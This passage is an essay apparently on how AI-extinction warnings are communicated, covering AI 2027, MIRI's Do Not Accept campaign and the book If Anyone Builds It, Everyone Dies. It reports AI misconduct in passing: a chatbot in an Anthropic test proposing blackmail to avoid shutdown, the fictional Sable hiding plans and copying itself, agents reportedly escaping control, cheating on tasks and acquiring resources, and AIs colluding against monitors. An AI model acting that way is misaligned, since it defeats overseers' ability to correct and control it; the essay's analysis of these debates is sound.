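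Soares's other evidence is the response to advance copies of his book with Yudkowsky, which does not soften its claims. He recalls that they approached seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one was too busy. People they reached through distant acquaintances also responded well. But few of the celebrities they emailed replied, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Several members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would do so in public when he was writing. Willingness to endorse a book also depends on who wrote it and how well it is written, and no one sent the same people a milder version for comparison.

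Soares says in a footnote that by cowardice he means the content of a message, not its tone, and he accepts that arrogance can cause a backlash. This doesn't fit well with his argument about shame, which is mostly about a speaker's demeanour. Content and tone can vary separately. ControlAI's campaigners say something extreme while being modest about their own authority. They use the list of famous signatories to start a conversation, whereas Soares would use it to challenge a sceptic. One person who replied to Soares agreed that a confident speaker puts others at ease, so that they voice their real objections, but thought it was a mistake to act as if a belief were obvious to people who don't find it obvious.

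### The fear of losing credibility

In 2023, a group of anonymous critics who were themselves worried about AI published a long assessment of Conjecture, a London company working on AI alignment. Most of it concerned the company's research and management. But the critics also thought there was a reasonable risk that Conjecture's outreach to policymakers and journalists, including that of its chief executive, Connor Leahy, was "alarmist and may decrease the credibility" of existential risk as a concern. They feared it would stop other groups from forming relationships with officials later.

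The argument behind this is sound. Officials meet few people who talk about AI and extinction, so the first one they meet may shape how they respond to the rest. An organisation that alienates a minister harms both itself and other organisations, which have no say in its approach.

The evidence was weak. The critics had heard that Conjecture was losing goodwill among policymakers, but they gave no details because their sources wanted confidentiality. They also complained about how the company had presented its own standing, so any ill will may have had little to do with alarming language. Conjecture called the assessment "a hit piece", said it could not answer accusations without knowing the details, and suggested that disagreements over strategy were turning into attacks on its reputation. It thought people who wanted to slow the race to build powerful AI should push for a ban on superintelligence.

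Leahy now directs ControlAI's work in the United States, where it reports that it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. The concern's credibility has plainly not collapsed in the meantime. But the critics worried about people being put off, and a count of supporters leaves those people out. García Martínez observes that British parliamentarians are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time. About half of those briefed did not sign, and nobody knows whether they are now more or less willing to meet the next person who wants to talk about AI.

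### Whether a blunt flank helps the moderates

One reader of the 2023 critique asked whether alarmism might help moderates by making their proposals sound reasonable. The reader cited Linus Pauling, the chemist who campaigned against nuclear weapons tests in the 1950s and 1960s, sued the government over fallout and picketed the White House. The reader thought Pauling's extreme position made mainstream calls for disarmament look moderate. But Pauling was a Nobel laureate whom President Kennedy invited to dinner, so his case can't show what a less eminent campaigner would achieve.

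Researchers on social movements call it a positive radical flank effect when radicals increase support for moderates, and a negative one when they reduce it. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change.

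In the climate experiment, about 1,650 people first read about a group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and others that it wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year. In some versions its members held peaceful marches and teach-ins, and in others they damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group, Global Warming Warning, and rated their support for it. The table gives the average ratings.

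| First group's aim | Peaceful tactics | Violent tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-out over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| End all use within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Violent tactics by the first group raised average support for the moderates from 69.3 to 73.2, a small but statistically significant effect of about a seventh of a standard deviation. Readers saw the moderates as less radical by comparison and identified with them more. The first group's aim did not significantly affect support for the moderates in either experiment.

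This weakens the radical-flank defense of blunt talk about AI. In the experiments, only radical tactics reliably helped the moderates, while radical aims just made the radicals themselves less popular. Among people reading about animal rights, average support for the first group was 4.46 if it wanted better conditions on farms and 2.53 if it wanted to end all human consumption of animals. ControlAI has a radical aim, but its tactics are meetings, letters and amendments, and Soares is asking people to change what they say.

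The experiments also made it easier to contrast the groups, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge, because people read about one straight after the other. A minister who hears an alarming pitch in March and a moderate one in October may think of both as AI doom. Opponents can encourage this by treating the two groups as one, which nobody did in the experiments. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues later ran two similar experiments, on a British protest over university catering and an American campaign against fracking, and found no consistent benefit.

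*They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained support by openly distancing themselves from radicals. Moderates in AI policy could copy them by telling legislators that talk of extinction goes too far. That might help pass a reporting law, but moderates who privately share ControlAI's fears would be misleading the legislators they advise and making it harder to ask for stronger measures later.

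## AI 2027 and Do Not Accept: a story and an advertisement

ControlAI's campaigners explain the danger to one legislator at a time. In April 2025 a small group of forecasters tried to reach far more people with *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which companies build superintelligence and, in one of two endings, it wipes out humanity. In November 2026 MIRI tried something much shorter, a cinema film called *Do Not Accept*, with matching posters. Both depend heavily on form. The forecasters backed their story with long technical supplements, while MIRI put most of its argument on a website.

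### Why forecasters wrote a story

Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published an earlier scenario that forecast the course of AI year by year up to 2026. He got some of it wrong, including a wave of AI propaganda that never came, but the general picture held up well. OpenAI later hired him, and he left in a public dispute in 2024.

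In *AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research itself, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. China steals the leading American model, and both countries cut corners on safety to stay ahead. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race continues and the AI eventually kills everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company catches its AI working against it and slows down.

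Kokotajlo explained why AI 2027 is a story to the journalist Jasmine Sun in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. He finds that writing out events in order makes him notice consequences he would otherwise miss. During one of the team's war games, for example, somebody suggested that advanced AI could build a working lie detector. The team realised that China and the United States could then question each other's leaders about whether they were breaking a treaty, and that a president could test officials for loyalty. Putting dates on events also lets critics hold the forecaster to them.

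Scott Alexander, who joined the project as a volunteer, aimed more to persuade. He wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that he hoped the story would make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible", or at least get people to say exactly where they disagreed.

Kokotajlo says the team chose the events in *AI 2027* as its best guess about the future, not to entertain or to prove that everyone will die. After more than 100 people had commented on a draft, Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. Few, if any, in this field have tried to separate substance from style more cleanly. Alexander's role is a little surprising, because he distrusts narrative as a symmetric weapon. By his reasoning, the popularity of *AI 2027* is not evidence that it is accurate.

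### The supplements

The five supplements cover computing power, when AI will automate coding, the speed of progress after that, the goals AI systems might have, and security. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander credits them with turning a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution", but says many people seemed not to know they existed.

The supplements can persuade by either route. People who read them can check the team's reasons, while people who only notice the charts and code learn that the team worked hard, and would be just as impressed if the calculations were wrong.

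One calculation did have a serious problem. Part of the forecast extrapolated the length of the tasks AI can do, assuming that each doubling would come faster than the last. A critic found that this assumption overwhelmed everything else, so that even starting from "a sloth with an abacus," the forecast would reach human-level AI within a few years. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the team admitted to a "quick-and-dirty" implementation and agreed to make clearer how much depended on the assumption. It still thought accelerating growth was a real possibility, and said it had relied more on a second method, which estimated how long AI would take to get from passing benchmarks to doing real work. Few people who read only the story can have known about this dispute.

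### Who read it

Within a few weeks almost a million people had visited the website, and 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Kokotajlo appeared on the *New York Times* technology podcast and the conservative host Glenn Beck's show, and team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* analysed nine Chinese items about the scenario, including mainstream news, forum threads and videos. Kokotajlo told Sun that many people at AI companies expected something like his scenario but were too busy building it to write about it.

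The most powerful known reader of *AI 2027* was J. D. Vance, who told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. One critic took this as proof that the scenario had failed, because the man leading the White House's work on AI had read it and come away thinking about the arms race.

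One answer is weak evidence for that, and Vance may have worried about China long before he read anything by Kokotajlo. But a story about two countries racing for superintelligence can easily leave a reader wanting his own country to win, and Kokotajlo knew this. He worried that AI companies would put *AI 2027* in their pitches to investors and cite it to justify cutting corners on safety. He decided they would have found another excuse anyway, and that warning people was worth it.

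### Why a detailed story can seem too likely

The main objection to *AI 2027* is that vivid detail makes a chain of uncertain steps feel more likely than it is. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Every step sounds like a safe bet, but the whole story has a probability of

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

With ten such steps, the probability falls to 11%. Each added detail lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged. People often feel that a detail makes the outcome more likely, because it can supply a cause and make the outcome easier to imagine. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, which means judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

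Experts make this mistake too. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second group's typical estimate was 0.47%, more than three times the first group's 0.14%, even though any future with both events includes a break in relations.

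When Sun raised the objection, Kokotajlo agreed that the probability of "literally this scenario" was extremely small. He described the scenario as one branch of a tree of possible futures, useful because the real future will probably resemble it in broad terms. The two endings were meant to show some of the branching, and the team was working on more. It had also held a contest for other people's scenarios, but received only about 15, most of them poor.

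The reply is correct but incomplete. The important question is whether AI is likely to escape human control soon, and that could happen in many ways. If there were 20 mutually exclusive stories of how it might happen, each with a 1% chance of coming true, the chance of disaster would be 20%. But a reader who has seen only one of them has little idea how many others there are or how likely they are, and will probably judge the danger by how convincing that one felt. In Sun's summary, the critics Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang made a related complaint that the scenario used its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable and obscured what people could still do about it.

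A single storyline also tends to show AI developing too fast. The AI Futures Project gave an example in which a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening and slowing AI down. A writer who includes only events that are more likely than not will leave out all three. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praised the scenario highly but found it unrealistically smooth for much the same reason.

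Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* recommended reading it both as a forecast and as speculative fiction meant to convert the reader. *AI 2027* works well as either, but a reader who doesn't separate the two may take the fiction's persuasiveness as evidence for the forecast.

### How the dates moved

The title overstated the team's confidence even at publication. Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028, meaning he thought it equally likely to come before or after then. The others had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as faster than about 80% of the futures they expected. The team kept 2027 because, Alexander joked, it "would be annoying to change", and because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year.

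The dates then slipped further. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder was late 2029. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the story's predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace. The team later raised that figure to about 75%.

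The forecasts then began to move earlier. In April 2026, Kokotajlo brought his forecast for the automated coder forward to mid-2028, because AI had improved at programming faster than he expected (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The dates moved slightly earlier again in August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up engineers. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, then estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this acceleration had come five months earlier than in the story. On 10 November they wrote that they all now expected AI able to replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone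 deliberately slowed progress.

This makes *AI 2027* look much better than it did a year ago, when sceptics could point out that its forecast dates had moved later. It doesn't show that readers in 2025 were right to feel sure, because the authors weren't sure either. The revisions are a good record of people changing their minds in public, but they appear in blog posts full of model parameters, which few readers of the original will have followed. Sun had wanted the website to keep showing new evidence and how it affected the forecast, which would have helped.

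### The video and the cost of a minute's attention

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, made a film of the scenario for YouTube in 2025, called *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*. The team hoped for 15,000 to 50,000 views. The film had 8.9 million by the end of the year and later passed 10 million. The team credits its success to the story, the cinematic lighting, the strong opening and the presenter, Aric Floyd, a former actor who knows the subject well. The team also kept testing titles and thumbnails after the launch.

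Viewers mostly loved the video, although some called it speculative or alarmist. One critic complained that it didn't really make an argument. Another thought it should have told viewers how much the scenario depended on its authors' guesses. The team came to feel that it had been "circling around the central message", and made a later video to take viewers through the whole argument.

The film was cheap for its reach. It cost about $160,000, including staff time, and people watched it for a total of 1.4 million hours, or 525 minutes per dollar. The average viewer watched for nine or ten minutes, just under a third of the film.

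Marcus Abramovitch, a grantmaker, tried to compare such videos across channels. The formula of Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, adjusts the minutes watched for quality:

adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

The last three terms are weights for how influential the viewers are, how well the video conveys its point, and how much the funder agrees with it. For example, Abramovitch estimated that viewers had spent 31.6 million minutes on the videos of Robert Miles, who has been explaining AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. This estimate assumes that they watched a third of each video. Abramovitch also estimated that the videos had cost about $1 million, which gives 31.6 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch gave Miles a combined weight of 12, all of it for his audience, which raises the result to about 379 adjusted minutes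 per dollar.

The weight of 12 is the weakest part of the estimate. In the discussion under *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch said he had asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched. All of them mentioned Miles, and three said they worked in the field because of him. But people who can name several AI safety creators mostly care about AI safety already, so the survey misses those who watched Miles and didn't become interested. If both audiences count as average, the *AI 2027* film delivers 17 times as many minutes per dollar as Miles's videos. Applying the weight of 12 to his videos reduces the film's advantage to about 1.4 times.

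The basic data were shaky too. One creator, whom Abramovitch had scored at 18 adjusted minutes per dollar, got 389 using his own figures for costs and viewing time. Abramovitch defended his treatment of costs because he had counted unpaid work for everyone. Overall, he found that good channels produce 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, while Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* advertised about 120 unadjusted minutes under the heading "attention arbitrage". Abramovitch estimated that advertisers get only about eight minutes per dollar on YouTube or at the Super Bowl. The gap is so large that even if these estimates are well off, the videos are almost certainly a cheap way to get attention.

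80,000 Hours says it doesn't know whether its videos affect behaviour, and guesses that an hour of watching them is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website.

### Paying influencers

Some groups have decided that it is easier to reach people through online creators than to build their own audience. A *Washington Post* article from April 2026, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), described how these groups were sponsoring and training creators. ControlAI's own YouTube videos had received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026 combined. One paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million, and an episode that ControlAI sponsored on *SciShow*, Hank Green's science channel, got 1.8 million.

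The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. In Berkeley, the Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen established creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they made in that time was about AI's effects on society. They could choose which effects to cover. Janet Oganah, whose TikTok audience is about 70% women, mostly talks about jobs. These efforts partly provide the wider range of messengers that people had asked for after the 2023 statement, although not all of these messengers warn about extinction.

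Green is an odd messenger for that warning, because he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He says he wants his viewers to hear a variety of views. A sponsored episode therefore lets ControlAI use his popularity even though he doesn't agree with the warning, and viewers who trust him could assume that he does.

Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, gave the fellows an example of how much presentation matters. One of his videos covered a test by Anthropic in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the idea of using blackmail to prevent it. The video flopped at first. Spartz then found a detail deep in Anthropic's paper that let him replace "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video went on to get 10 million views. The video described a real experiment, but many more people saw only the title and may have concluded that an AI had killed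 somebody.

Alexander's phrase "symmetric weapons" fits paid creator videos, because the other side can hire creators too. According to *WIRED* excerpts published by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), marketing agencies were offering influencers about $5,000 per TikTok video to promote an industry-backed group's message about beating China, with suggested lines that began "I just learned that".

### The Do Not Accept campaign

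MIRI said in 2024 that it would like to expand into videos and possibly film. For *Do Not Accept* it hired Don't Panic, an advertising agency that has made campaign films for charities such as Shelter and Samaritans. The campaign's idea is that AI companies have signed everyone up to terms that nobody agreed to. Its main image is a close-up of a girl's eye with an X reflected in it. MIRI planned to show the film in cinemas and put up advertisements in New York.

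*Do not accept* is a website laid out like a contract. The first clause is "You accept that our AIs are already escaping our control." The next ones say that the companies don't understand how their systems work, keep breaking their safety promises, will very likely kill everyone, and can't stop because someone else might get there first. Visitors can open each clause to see the evidence, such as an incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on another company's servers. At the end, they can add their names to say that they do not accept.

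On 10 November a LessWrong user, rcc (2026), doubted in *rcc's Shortform* that the film would convince anyone new to the subject. It doesn't define superintelligence, and it tells viewers that superintelligence threatens everything they love without saying why. rcc didn't object to appealing to emotion, but thought an effective appeal makes people feel bad about something and then asks them to prevent that same thing. In rcc's view, this film makes people feel bad about extinction, which they already opposed, and then asks them to stop superintelligence without explaining how it leads to extinction. Viewers have to visit the website to find out, which rcc compared to an advertisement that claims scientists are trying to kill you and gives a web address.

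Caleb Biddulph replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know from films like *The Terminator* what a hostile AI might do. He thought AI risk had plenty of introductions for people who enjoy arguments, but too few for people who respond better to emotion first and reasons later. rcc answered that most people's idea of AI comes from bad customer-service chatbots, which makes the Terminator seem far-fetched. Seth Herd thought almost any advertising was better than none, because people who never see advertisements about a problem will assume that few others care about it, so even a bare reminder is useful.

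Herd's point, which resembles the Center for AI Safety's hope of creating common knowledge, is the best defence of the film. It also explains why the film might work on people who are already uneasy and fail with everyone else. rcc is right that viewers who have no idea why AI would be dangerous won't learn why from the film. But the campaign does argue that companies shouldn't take such risks without asking. A viewer who believes the risk is real can accept that argument without knowing how AI might kill people.

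The website supports that belief less well than its other claims. For the clause about killing everyone, it cites the 2023 extinction statement, the 2025 superintelligence statement, an opinion poll and a United Nations report on species extinction. Most of this is evidence that people are worried. The 2023 statement says only that reducing the risk should be a global priority, and some of its signatories would certainly reject "very likely".

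MIRI does not appear to have published any results yet. The website collects email addresses so that it counts each person once, which should eventually give a reliable number of signatures. That number will not show how many signers already agreed before they saw the film.

### Warnings that are too light or too careful

In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, published a day after rcc's criticism, the programmer and blogger Alex Wennerberg (2026) complained about the opposite kind of message. The AI Futures Project had warned in a new forecast that humanity would be "in a very bad position" if AI began to improve itself. In a long post responding to the forecast, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had given a roughly 20% chance that AI would leave the reader dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally within a year. Wennerberg thought that both had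 buried an astonishing claim under dry qualifications.

His other example was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic. Hubinger had written that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Wennerberg thought Hubinger made it sound like a "fun little factoid". He wrote that most people who believed such a thing would be distraught, so when researchers report it calmly, outsiders conclude that they don't mean it. He found the protesters of Stop AI, some of whom have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates, easier to believe, even if they seemed "a little bit mad".

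Wennerberg's only evidence about audiences is his own reaction and the laughter he got when he raised the subject at a book talk. Some of what he objects to is also substance rather than style. Shlegeris thinks the chance is about 20%, so he would be misreporting his own opinion if he shouted that AI will kill us all, as Stop AI's posters do. But he could have put the 20% in his first sentence just as accurately. Calm also doesn't always suggest insincerity, since patients expect a doctor to deliver a terrible diagnosis without panicking.

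Patients also expect a doctor's recommendation to fit the diagnosis, and Wennerberg has a better point here. He mocks the idea that someone who puts the chance of extinction above 10% would respond by taking a senior job at a company building the technology. Hubinger may have good reasons, such as believing that the company would build it anyway, and less safely, without him. But a listener who doesn't know those reasons will judge the warning partly by Hubinger's job, and a more anxious tone would not change that.

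## The book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put their central claim in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Little, Brown published in September 2025. MIRI called the book its "major attempt" to warn policymakers and the public. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares described it as about 60,000 words for a broad audience. Both men had spent years writing for people who enjoy long technical arguments, but here they opened many chapters with parables, devoted one of the book's three parts to a story about extinction, and moved much of the detail to a website.

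### The argument and its packaging

Kraus (2025) sets out the book's argument in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the law and security site Lawfare. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, and nothing in physics rules it out. Engineers grow an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and nobody can read those numbers to find out what it will do. A system that succeeds at hard tasks will behave as though it wants things, just as a chess program behaves as though it wants to win. Its goals will match its designers' aims only loosely, much as evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced but left them craving ice cream. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for people and could easily defeat them. Engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, but the methods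 must work the first time on a system that could. The authors therefore want an international treaty to stop the research and monitor the chips it needs.

In the text, Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI, but the title omits this limit. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* points out a footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares hope that superhuman minds will eventually help "fill the stars with fun and wonder", which few people would guess from the cover. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the claim is likely to be true but is less sure than the authors, and rewords the title in *Book Review* as "everyone (probably) dies". Williams (2026), in *Book review*, a post on a sustainability blog, considered the title hyperbolic.

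One of the book's parables shows how quickly the form can explain an idea. Two million years ago, gods are playing a game with species as their pieces, and the god of the early humans announces that it has nearly won. The others are baffled, since its apes have no claws, armour or poison. The redwood-god can't see how an animal could reach the moon without a metabolism that makes rocket fuel. Within a page, a reader understands how intelligence can beat abilities that look more dangerous, and why onlookers might not see it coming.

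Another chapter follows a chatbot called Mink, which its makers train to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent, puts people in cages and makes them chat with constant delight. In more complicated versions, Mink may prefer artificial chat partners, find nonsense strings more satisfying than conversation, or like its partners angry. Each version takes Mink further from what its makers intended. The versions are meant to show that training can produce goals as hard to predict as the peacock's tail.

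*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts most of its answers to objections in an online supplement, as *AI 2027* does. The supplement also lists cases of real AI systems misbehaving, so people who read only the book miss much of the evidence for its argument.

Many of the book's endorsers came from outside the field. MIRI (2025) named the actor Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon, the musician Grimes and the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. The computer security expert Bruce Schneier, who also endorsed the book, can judge one part of the argument, whether a clever adversary would get past human defences. Bernanke and Goldberg can't tell a reader much about how AI training works, but they show that people quite unlike Yudkowsky take him seriously, which has practical value. One campaigner wrote in *Today might be my last birthday* that the endorsements, like the 2023 extinction statement,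 had made it much easier to get people to pay attention.

### Why MIRI wanted an absolute claim

The year before the book came out, Scott Alexander was helping to award AI safety grants. He asked MIRI why he should fund it rather than a group with Harvard graduates or Geoffrey Hinton as its spokesman. MIRI answered "moral clarity", he reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*.

Most people in AI safety, including Alexander, put the chance that AI will turn against humanity at perhaps 5% to 30%, and they look for gradual improvements. He guesses that MIRI's figure is 95% to 99%, and says MIRI sees gradual improvements as about as useful as a hard hat against an asteroid. He observes that both camps say what they believe, and that each also thinks its own message is better public relations. The moderates expect caution to keep officials and companies talking to them, while MIRI thinks the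 public might rise up against AI if somebody made the case without hedging.

The book is blunt partly because bluntness is accurate. A writer who puts the risk at 98%, rather than 20%, would mislead readers with a mild title. It is less clear that bluntness also persuades, and Alexander gives a reason for doubt. He thinks people dismiss the danger from AI because it isn't obviously real and, if it were, they would have to change everything, which would be inconvenient. They dismiss other alarms the same way, from falling sperm counts to dying bees, and this habit has saved them from many pointless upheavals. A convincing book might therefore have to explain why AI is an exception. Stating the danger more starkly doesn't explain that, and could make it sound more like the other alarms.

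The authors are just as blunt about enforcing the treaty, which they say could mean bombing data centres in a country that refuses to comply, even one that threatens nuclear war. Alexander considers this ordinary arms control. But hostile critics love to quote this part, so he wishes the authors had spent less time on it and more on how to get the major powers to sign.

The book's tone is gentler than its claim. A MIRI employee admitted in *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that some people find Yudkowsky's other writing off-putting or arrogant, but called the book measured. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a critical review in the magazine *Asterisk*, found it "marginally less condescending" than the authors' earlier work. Alexander credits Soares with tempering Yudkowsky, who did not have that help in the interviews that listeners complained about.

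### What the parables did for readers

Critics disagreed about whether the book was clear. According to Kris Yotam's wiki entry *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, David Shariatmadari wrote in *The Guardian* that it was "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow", while Stephen Marche of *The New York Times* compared it to a Scientology manual and said reading it felt like being trapped in a room with irritating students on their first mushroom trip. Collier thought the book more accessible than its predecessors but "significantly less coherent", with premises the authors never fully explain. The Mindplex critic called it well written but rejected its conclusion.

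In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the book offered stories in place of evidence. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI agents, so they have an obvious interest in the question, and they say themselves that critics accuse their work of endangering the world. In the chapter on why AI systems would end up with alien goals, they counted about 800 words of dialogue between two fictional aliens and over 1,400 words about Mink, but found almost no empirical research. They also said that an extended metaphor is hard to answer because the book's authors never state their premises.

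A LessWrong user, S.K., replied by restating each chapter of the book, usually in one sentence. Alexander and Kraus easily found the same argument, and Barnett and colleagues summarise it well, so the premises can't be very hard to find. But S.K. conceded that Yudkowsky's love of metaphor is "an unfortunate quirk" that hurts how people receive his arguments.

Barnett and colleagues also use a story. They write that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, but that nobody should believe this without specific evidence. Likewise, they argue, people should not suspect friendly chatbots of hiding murderous goals. The story is as vivid as the one about Mink and supports the opposite conclusion. Parables are therefore symmetric weapons in Alexander's sense, and readers need some other reason to decide whether an AI system is more like a kind colleague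 or more like Mink.

In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, a reviewer from outside the field found that the chapter openings gave an intuition and a concrete picture of what was coming, but asked whether the plausible narrative was also true. The authors' credentials did not reassure the reviewer, since neither is a machine-learning researcher or takes part in experiments on leading AI systems. Yudkowsky's own rule about authority is that credentials should stop mattering once a reader has the argument and can follow it. The reviewer could follow the book's stories but could not use them to check whether training really produces strange goals.

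The longest story is about an AI called Sable. It hides its plans from its developers, steals a copy of itself, pays for computing power with stolen cryptocurrency, and releases a disease that gives people cancer. Governments then give it vast resources to look for cures. Alexander, comparing the story with *AI 2027*, which he had helped write, found it unnecessarily dramatic. Critics of *AI 2027* worried that vivid detail makes a story seem too likely, but Alexander feared that each twist in Sable's story would give readers another chance to say it "sounds kind of crazy".

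Part of Alexander's complaint is about substance. Sable becomes dangerous through an invented technique that lets it think much better when it runs on more chips. This assumes one of MIRI's most disputed beliefs, that a single AI will go from safe to dangerous too fast for anyone to notice. Alexander thought Yudkowsky and Soares should have argued for something like this if they expect it, and had rigged the story if they don't.

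### Objections that better writing would not answer

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the only question that matters about such a book is whether its central claim is correct. Kraus thinks the authors left this open because they did not settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned superintelligence would win, or what will happen before anyone builds one. The authors answer versions of these objections in the book and the supplement, both written before the reviews came out.

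To argue that alignment is difficult, the authors rely heavily on comparisons with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, where engineers may discover a mistake too late to fix it. Kraus warns that analogies can mislead when a technology has no clear precedent. The authors admit in the supplement that some comparisons make alignment look easier, but point out that nuclear weapons, unlike superintelligence, don't copy or improve themselves. Kraus replies that this is just another analogy. He notes that nuclear weapons developed from explosives, while the precursors of superintelligence so far are mostly harmless chat assistants. Another reader, in *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, rejects the authors' comparison of AI safety researchers to alchemists, arguing that the researchers, unlike alchemists, don't fail consistently.

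The analogy with evolution matters most, and Barnett and colleagues object to it. Evolution can change only genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI systems, adjusts every number in the network directly. They think training is more like bringing up a child, and a child who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too. S.K. answered that plenty of people have extramarital affairs despite what their society taught them. These examples show that upbringing works only some of the time, and we would need research on AI systems to learn how often training works.

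Kraus's most hopeful suggestion is that people could use AI to help solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to do this would be too clever to trust, and that people can't tell good solutions from bad ones. This seems too sweeping to Kraus, who thinks AI systems might become useful for such research before they become dangerous.

Both reviews object to the book's claim that humanity gets only one try. Barnett and colleagues argue that companies have made chatbots far more obedient by releasing them, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, and can continue to do so as AI slowly becomes more powerful. The book's supplement compares this to raising hostile dragons, which will "all look at each other and nod and then roast you" once they are adults, however slowly they grow up. The book is right that some system must be the first that could defeat humanity, however gradually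 it arrives. But if progress is gradual, engineers will already have tested their methods on something almost as capable, so the first real trial will be a smaller leap than the book suggests, though it could still go wrong.

Kraus also doubts that a misaligned AI would necessarily win. Better security could stop it from stealing a copy of itself, cheap AI monitors could read its messages, and by then there may be billions of other capable AI systems to oppose it. The book predicts that those systems would collude with it and leave humans out. Whether a misaligned AI would win therefore depends partly on how well engineers can align the other systems, because sufficiently aligned ones would refuse to collude.

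*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* charges that nothing could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. They see alien drives when a chatbot behaves badly, but treat good behaviour as weak evidence about its goals because its makers trained it to behave well. The supplement's examples of bad behaviour include Claude cheating on programming tasks and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues object that this behaviour is human rather than alien, since people cheat and Hitler was a person. S.K. offered a stranger example, a version of ChatGPT that became obsessed with spirals.

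A reader of Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it was a mistake to accept only empirical evidence. Defenders of MIRI have previously argued that if two theories make the same predictions, neither is more falsifiable than the other. That is a fair reply to the charge of unfalsifiability, but the book calls for a worldwide ban, and a sceptic can reasonably want more than a theory that present evidence doesn't rule out.

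There is now more evidence. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how OpenAI's agents got onto the internet in 2026, coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and were hacking other companies by July. Acquiring resources is far less serious than killing everyone, but it is closer to Sable's conduct than the examples people were arguing about in 2025.

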